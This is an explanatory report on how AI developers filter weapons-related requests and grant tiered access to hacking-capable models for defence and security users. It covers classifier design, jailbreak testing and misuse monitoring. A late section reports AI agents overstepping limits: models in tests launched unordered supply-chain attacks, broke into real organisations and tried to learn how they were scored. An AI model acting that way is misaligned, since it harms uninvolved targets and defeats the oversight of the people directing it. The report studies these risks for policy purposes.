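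This would work best for questions that a document answers directly. In the experiment, each summary contained the answer, so the results don't show that a filtered model can combine several documents or deal with a patient whose symptoms fit none of them. The medic would also need a connection to the library or a local copy of it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a technique applied after training, made models much worse at using hazardous information even when it was in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall. But circuit breaking would also stop the medic's model from using the treatment manual, so the developer would have to leave the technique out of the medic's version and accept weaker protection against misuse.

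Modules and added experts avoid that conflict, but someone has to control them. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer controls them and decides who gets which version. An army would then depend on its vendor's consent, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. It could instead keep the full version on its own classified network, as it kept the codes for its nuclear weapons, but it would then have to guard the model against theft.

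A defence user may also not notice a gap, because a model that never learned a subject may give a wrong answer instead of refusing. By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training text, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what they removed or how much. Without those details, an army has to find the gaps by testing each model on the army's own medical and protective questions before anyone relies on the answers.

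## Filtering requests about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

A request filter leaves a model's knowledge in place, and a developer can loosen the filter for one customer without retraining the model. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads.

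### Why the nuclear weapons agency wanted a filter

The NNSA also works to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A public model that helped people design a warhead would undermine that work. Filtering the public's requests does not deprive the agency of anything, because its own experts already have the information. Filtering is difficult, however, because reactors and bombs share much of their physics. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the aim as distinguishing a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

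Anthropic could not draw that line alone, because the details that matter most are classified. The NNSA had been testing Claude since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts tried to get dangerous information out of the model in a top secret environment. After a year of this, the two sides began work on the filter. Anthropic describes how they did it without exchanging secrets or users' conversations:

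1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
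4. The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were weapons prompts, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones if there were 300 in all. That is too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless prompts would still have had about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80.

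Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's own testing team, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running.

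Anthropic concludes that the filter works well in live use, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for it. Its testers' prompts were probably easier to detect than those of someone hiding their purpose. The company describes the live system as monitoring, so users whose conversations were wrongly flagged may never have noticed.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is moot if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets. This is a good objection to any claim that the filter guards secrets, but it is weaker if a model can help by collecting and explaining public material. The NNSA's test results would help settle the question, but Anthropic's announcement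 doesn't include them. A flagged conversation might also interest the NNSA even if the model couldn't provide useful information, because it shows that someone was looking for it.

The partnership became uncertain after President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology. The order therefore put at risk a safeguard that the government had helped to build. Other developers could still adopt it, since Anthropic had said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

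### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons use a more general method. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring, purifying and producing restricted chemicals in quantity. The allowed list includes school chemistry, common medicines and the properties of household chemicals. The developer then builds the filter in three steps:

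1. **Artificial examples.** A language model without safety training writes requests on every subject in the constitution, with both harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords them for variety.
2. **Training.** Two classifiers learn from these examples and from a large stock of ordinary harmless text.
3. **Live checks.** One classifier reads each request before the model answers. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through.

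Without the allowed list, the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests. To cover a new threat, the developer rewrites the list and generates new examples, without changing the main model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two main changes. The new classifier reads the answer together with the question, since the meaning of an answer often depends on the question. A simpler check, called a probe, also screens all traffic first. It uses numbers that the model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then determined whether to block. The probe can be overly sensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

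The table compares the two versions, using figures from both papers and from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in live traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% of requests |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Protection | Refused over 95% of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 14% without the filter | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts |

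At the rates in the table, a million requests would produce about 3,800 extra refusals with the first version and 500 with the second. Not all of this improvement comes from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again, it refused only 0.073% of live requests. Two intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one, at just under 0.04%. Part of the difference comes from the developer's choice of threshold, which is the score a classifier must give an exchange before the system blocks it. For most comparisons, the researchers set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

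The two protection figures measure different things, but Cunningham and colleagues also tested the older design with paid attackers. They counted a weakness as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts on the new system would have found about four, but they found one. This is encouraging, though with such small numbers the difference could be due to luck. In both papers, Anthropic is evaluating its own product.

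The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This difference matters particularly to scientists and is easy to miss in an average over all users.

### A million requests from the public

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones.

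| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

The filter blocks 1,095 requests, and fewer than 9% of them are harmful. The general formula is:

$$P = \frac{h\,c}{h\,c + (1-h)\,f}$$

Here $P$ is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, $h$ is the share of all requests that are harmful, $c$ is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Because $h$ is only 1 in 10,000, $P$ depends heavily on $f$. For at least half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter would have to block no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

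Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99.99% of the time on real traffic. The NNSA's test instead had nearly three worrying prompts for every harmless one, so its 96.2% accuracy doesn't show what share of flags in real traffic would be correct.

A developer might still accept these numbers for a public chatbot. About 1,000 people in a million have to rephrase a question or look elsewhere, and 95 attempts to get help with a weapon fail.

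### The same filter in a weapons-defence laboratory

Now suppose a laboratory develops gas detectors, protective masks and antidotes. Its staff also make a million requests, but a third of them touch on chemical or biological weapons. Only 20 requests are harmful, because the laboratory vets its staff.

The 0.1% rate should not be applied to the laboratory, because it is an average over members of the public, who hardly ever mention the subject. Suppose only 2,000 of the public's harmless requests touched on it, and the filter blocked half of those and nothing else. This would give the same 1,000 wrongful blocks. In the laboratory, the filter would also block half of the harmless requests on the subject, or about 167,000.

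A looser threshold would help the laboratory. Suppose it blocks 1% of harmless requests on the subject but catches only 40% of harmful ones.

| User and threshold | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, strict | 95 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Public, loose | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Laboratory, strict | 19 | 1 | 167,000 |
| Laboratory, loose | 8 | 12 | 3,300 |

For the public, the strict threshold wrongly blocks about 18 more requests for each extra harmful request it catches. For the laboratory, it wrongly blocks about 15,000 more. A developer who would accept up to 100 wrongful blocks to stop one harmful request should choose the strict threshold for the public and the loose one for the laboratory. Using the loose threshold for everyone would let through more than half of the public's harmful requests, and using the strict one for everyone would make the model nearly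 useless for the laboratory's main work.

The laboratory's 12 missed requests could still be more dangerous than the public's 60, because a disloyal chemist has training and equipment that most strangers lack. If so, catching a harmful request is worth more at the laboratory, but it would have to be worth hundreds of times more to justify the strict setting.

The Army veterans' questions showed that real users face the same problem. When Trump issued his order, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

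### Better filters and separate thresholds

The remedy with the fewest drawbacks is a more precise filter, which can reduce wrongful blocks for everyone. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and might give real help to somebody making a weapon. The company chose a broad filter because waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People with no interest in biology, including military planners, could therefore use the model sooner.

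When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less ability in biology, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The filter is still designed to block some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

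Filters can only be so precise, because some legitimate requests are the same as dangerous ones. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Fable 5 therefore still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admits professional researchers can't yet use it for biology or drug development.

The alternative is to offer the same model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic did this in September with Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the two are the same model. A biologist with access to Mythos 5.1 therefore gets its full ability, without the loss caused by removing knowledge in training.

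Separate thresholds bring their own costs. The developer has to test two settings, and somebody has to decide who belongs in which group.

### Exemptions for verified organisations

An exemption goes further than a looser threshold and removes the filter for a particular user or subject. Anthropic has allowed this since it introduced its stricter weapons safeguards in May 2025. In its report on them, Anthropic says that some users may have models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. Developers have since set up several programmes for biologists, most of which loosen the safeguards instead of removing them:

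- **Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI).** OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* presents this as a way to give defenders an advantage over people who would misuse biology. Vetted outside developers get GPT-Rosalind, a restricted life-sciences model, to build tools against pandemics and biological attacks. The programme began on 29 May 2026 and offered federal agencies early access, as reported by Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*.
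- **Special access for life science (OpenAI).** Selected institutions can use a less restricted version of OpenAI's services. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes.
- **Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic).** Life-science professionals get versions of Claude that are more permissive about biology, while its other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

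The exemptions depend on checks that a filter can't make. OpenAI asks applicants for biology access to prove their identity, employer and authority to apply, and to show that their research fits their institution's mission. It may then ask for more documents. It also reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls before admitting anyone to the special access programme.

A government laboratory can usually produce this paperwork. A small company with a promising detector may find it harder, and a hospital facing an unknown disease may not have time. Access can also depend on nationality. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations, so an allied country's biodefence laboratory had to wait while Anthropic and the US government arranged wider access.

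Verification also checks people and institutions once or at intervals, rather than checking each request, so a dishonest chemist at an honest institution could misuse its exemption. Narrow exemptions reduce the damage, since a team that works on vaccines doesn't need an exemption for nerve agents. But every extra category requires another decision about who qualifies, and a researcher whose project changes has to apply again.

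### Logging instead of blocking

A developer can also let a suspicious request through and record it for review. This suits a laboratory where most alarms are false, because work continues while the reviewer checks. The Pentagon's version of Claude already works this way. Anthropic's access programme for computer security similarly offers less blocking in return for stored records of use, though Anthropic allows some exceptions.

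With logging, the user has the answer before anyone reads the log. Logging may deter a disloyal employee who expects to stay in the job, but it will do little to stop an intruder using a stolen account. Logging is therefore best for requests where one answer adds little to what a trained person already knows, and worst for the few where a single answer could supply the missing step in making a weapon.

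Reviewing the log also takes time. With the strict threshold, a reviewer at the invented laboratory who spent two minutes on each of the 167,000 false alarms would need nearly three years. The looser threshold would cut this to about 14 working days, but the log would miss 12 of the 20 harmful requests. Reviewing related conversations together, as Anthropic did with the false alarms about the Middle East, could save much of the time at either threshold.

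Finally, the log would be sensitive, since a defence laboratory's questions could reveal which threats it can't yet counter. Few such laboratories would want a vendor to hold the log. Under a system that Anthropic planned to introduce in autumn 2026, business customers would store these records on infrastructure they control, and by default their own staff would carry out any human review. This would protect the laboratory's secrets, but the developer would have to trust the laboratory to investigate its own people.

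## Access to hacking ability for vetted users

Request filters work less well for hacking than for nuclear weapons, because people who defend computer systems need much the same help as people who attack them. Developers therefore also rely on access tiers based on who is asking.

### Why one skill serves both sides

Suppose a port runs its cranes with an old program. One of its engineers gives a model the code and asks it to find security flaws. A foreign intelligence officer who has obtained a copy does the same. Both then ask for an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. The officer wants to use it, while the engineer needs it to prove that the flaw is real and to check that a repair works. Their requests can be identical until the engineer asks for the repair.

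Training a model without this ability would also be difficult. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to general strength in coding and reasoning, which most customers want. REX, the method that moves a subject into removable experts, lowered one model's score on hacking questions to chance with little loss of performance elsewhere. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model that fails them might still find a flaw in code it can read.

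### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

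The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Automated tests had run the line of video code containing another flaw five million times without detecting it. Maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

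A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a total of more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 200 for each of about 50 partners. By then, progress depended on how quickly people could verify the flaws, tell the software's makers and write repairs, and no longer on how quickly flaws could be found. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, which had to meet its security requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

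### One model under two names

Anthropic sold its next model in two versions from 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose filters sent hacking and biology requests to a weaker model. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking filters.

In Anthropic's tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, but these tests didn't include attempts to evade the filters. People who did try to evade them spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on almost any request. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short first test. The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a security team would presumably trigger them far more often.

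The company kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it had replaced by late November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Since 6 October, security teams have applied for access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest, Specialized Access. The tiers also cover the company's cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, with good reason, because hacking ability had already spread beyond the Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% in a company test of hacking skill, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2.

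The evidence applicants must provide depends on the tier. Individuals show a government identity document, and organisations also provide their business registration. For Red Team Access, an organisation must carry out background checks and show that its testers are professionals, for example through certificates or past reports. A government team must also name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

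Mythos users must normally let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Automated checks search these records for misuse, and people can review what the checks flag.

### OpenAI's programmes and Astra

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It checked individuals' identities automatically and gave a few organisations more permissive models. It later added higher tiers with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for security work.

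Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders still faced high refusal rates from several developers' models. In August OpenAI expanded the programme, now called Daybreak, around two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red users. OpenAI had trained this model not only to refuse less than the ordinary version but also to be better at finding unknown flaws and developing exploits.

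In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking. With suitable tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains. The public version reviews code for security problems but won't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

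A small group of testers got full access first. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. That access had not arrived by 21 November, and only Red users had Astra with fewer refusals.

The table sets out both companies' tiers, based on Anthropic's rules in early December and OpenAI's in late November.

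| Access | Open to | What the models will help with |
|---|---|---|
| Public Claude models | Anyone | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Verified organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Writing exploits and attacking systems with permission |
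| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Permitted attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Public OpenAI models | Anyone | Reviewing and patching code, anticipating threats |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Verified organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking patches, but with Astra's standard safeguards |
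| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved organisations | Writing exploits and permitted test attacks, using Astra or a specialised model |

OpenAI's individual users must pass an identity check and have a physical security key. Approval doesn't automatically exempt users from having their data stored. In OpenAI's newer tools, the looser setting is off by default, so a user approved for dangerous work still does everyday work under the ordinary limits. Some safeguards remain even in the Red tier.

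These tiers suit a military that wants to defend its own networks or test them by attacking them, but not one that wants to attack an enemy. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier, and OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. That rules out an enemy's air defence network, even if attacking it would be lawful in war.

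An arms manufacturer might also struggle to gain access. In October, Anthropic warned on its *Cyber Verification Program* page that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on the capabilities or use them for other purposes. Anthropic had removed the warning by 2 December, but may still apply the same caution when it reviews applications.

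### The NSA's reported use of Mythos

A government agency can negotiate its own terms instead of joining a commercial tier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and attacks foreign networks, reportedly did so with Anthropic. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March.

In April, TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban*, citing Axios, reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. In early June, TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relayed a Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations. Half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency to adapt the model and guide its use, though it was unclear whether they helped with live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the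 report, and Anthropic did not comment.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the supply of Anthropic's models to the NSA, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The draft contract reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the words "any lawful use", and the White House wanted to use it as a template for other companies. These terms are surprising because, if the report is accurate, the White House accepted a limit on surveillance much like one that Hegseth had refused from the same vendor.

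The deal also had a practical reason. Intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos could run on older chips. The agency may have needed the model too badly to argue over the contract. If so, the deal is weak evidence that the government had changed its mind about vendors' limits.

Under Secretary Michael, who led the case against Anthropic, treated Mythos as an exception. In May he called it "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was handling it, according to Freedom Bunker.

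The government then interrupted access itself. The Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Anthropic suspended both models. On 24 June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the cuts in access had reached the NSA. The agency could therefore lose a tool through a decision by the White House as well as by a vendor.

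Public evidence about the NSA's use since then is poor. In August, a Russian security news site claimed that the agency was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks (Antipov, 2026, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*), but a headline is not enough evidence for that claim.

The government's position was still divided in early December. The designation remained in force while Anthropic sought a rehearing. On 20 November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude "for sort of war activities" or in its supply chain, which doesn't rule out security work at the NSA. Meanwhile, the government was helping Anthropic decide who could have its least restricted hacking tools. Seventeen former national security officials pointed to this kind of contradiction in an October court brief. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials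 Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as evidence of what could be lost by excluding the company.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Giving a vetted user access doesn't ensure that the model will stay within the user's orders. Britain's AI Security Institute tested this on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software or a supplier the target relies on. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

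A military cyber unit might use an AI model to watch an enemy's air defence network, under orders not to disturb it. If the network is hard to enter, the model might tamper with a product from one of the network's software suppliers. If hospitals in a neutral country use the same product, the unit would have put them at risk without its commander approving the action or a lawyer reviewing it. The enemy might also notice the tampering and close off the access the unit already had. Some commanders would welcome a model that found an unexpected route, but they would want it to propose the route before using it.

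Even a fairly low rate becomes a problem over several operations. If each operation carries the same chance $p$ of an unordered attack, and the operations are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ operations is:

$$R = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Over five operations, Astra's rate gives an 82% chance of at least one unordered attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol's gives 28%. To keep the chance below 5%, a commander would need a model with a rate of about 1%. Real operations will differ from the simulation, so these figures illustrate the scale of the risk and are not forecasts.

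The institute's figures count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries to exceed its orders and how often it succeeds. The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% doesn't necessarily mean that Astra is more inclined to try, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried nearly as often but failed more. A commander has reason to worry in either case, since a more capable model would turn more of the same bad decisions into real attacks.

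OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to harmful requests. Both results can be right, because a model can get better at refusing harmful requests while still doing things nobody asked for. The institute also tested a version without filters, and OpenAI has added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, so ordinary Daybreak users should see fewer such attacks than the simulation suggests. A military customer might get less protection if it runs a model on a classified network where the vendor can't watch or intervene, as with Claude Gov.

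The problem also occurs outside simulations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scoring them, rather than to follow any order to attack the company.

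GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in the break-in, according to OpenAI's account in Fame Systems' *Cybersecurity & Protection*. OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Some of the safeguards that block vetted users' legitimate work may also keep the model from attacking strangers, so a developer that loosens them for these users needs to check whether the model becomes more likely to carry out such attacks.

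Anthropic has had similar trouble. When it launched Mythos 5, it reported that the model showed little misaligned behaviour in automated tests. In July it disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

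Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The release would have earned OpenAI money, but a military customer had as much reason as anyone to want it delayed. By 21 November OpenAI's access rules listed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Red users can run with fewer refusals. The listing doesn't show how often the new model acts outside its authorised scope, and a commander would need that figure before relying on it.

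Limits outside the model can help in the meantime. Red Team Access already requires organisations to control which outside addresses their systems can reach. This can contain a model that goes beyond its task, but not if it does so through a connection its work requires.

### Objections to access tiers

#### Private companies choose the winners

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm with access to Mythos can find flaws that its rivals miss. Several of the first Glasswing partners were among the world's largest companies, and OpenAI's first full-access testers for Astra were anonymous. OpenAI also sees security sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so it has a financial interest in deciding who may buy.

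The companies have partly addressed this. Anthropic now publishes its criteria, accepts individual researchers in its lowest tier, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It has offered $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Between April and November it cut the price of Mythos from $25 to $8 per million input tokens. However, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Independent appeals would protect against favouritism better than published criteria alone.

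#### Access can leak

Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations. If each used all 25 of its places in Specialized Access, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted version of the model. If thieves took over 1 in 1,000 of those people's accounts each year, they would have five accounts a year, and one might be enough to prepare a serious attack.

The companies respond with background checks, security keys and stored records. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that access is riskiest when users can instruct the model directly. Anthropic therefore also offers some customers a tool that runs Mythos in the background and gives them only a finished product, such as a suggested patch. They can't ask it for an exploit. This works well for an organisation that wants its software repaired, but not for a military red team,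 which has to attack systems itself to test their defences.

Access tiers don't help if somebody steals the model's weights, because the thief could then run the model without those restrictions. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra for this reason, among other precautions.

Foreign customers have an extra reason to worry about stored records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring now comes close to giving the government a possible view of customers' data.

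#### Vetting takes time

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team decisions were taking longer in early December because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five working days after approval. Attackers who use stolen accounts or unrestricted models avoid these delays.

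Most organisations can avoid the delay by applying before they need access, and applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait if they qualify for it. The delay is harder to avoid when an organisation learns during an attack that its tier doesn't cover the work. A vendor could approve some military teams in advance to switch on a higher tier during an attack, with a review afterwards, much as nuclear lock codes could be sent to the field in an emergency.

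#### Allies can be left out

Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries, but the export controls followed ten days later. When they ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. An allied air force without access could give attackers the easiest way into a network it shares with American units.

Repairs to shared software protect everyone who installs them, so an ally that runs OpenBSD gained from Glasswing without being a member. Those repairs don't cover software the ally wrote for its own radars or ships. For those systems, it needs its own access or an American team it trusts with the code.

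#### Open-weight models may soon catch up

If open-weight models are only a few months behind, anyone will soon have abilities like Mythos Preview's without asking for permission. Anthropic expected from the start that such capabilities would soon spread, and described Glasswing as a head start for defenders. Competitors could shorten that head start by training their own models on Fable's answers, which Anthropic tries to detect.

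The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Suppose, for example, that they know of 10,000 serious flaws and repair 1,500 a month. If attackers get an equally capable model after four months, 4,000 flaws are still open. Keeping the model restricted for two more months would reduce that to 1,000, but so would repairing 2,250 a month from the beginning. A developer has little control over when a rival publishes its model's weights, whereas governments and companies can hire people to write and install patches.

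For a military, installing patches may be the slowest step in fixing a vulnerability. A ship at sea or a radar on alert can't always stop for an update, and engineers have to check that a patch doesn't break the system it protects. An armed force with early access to Mythos could use up its whole head start testing and installing patches.
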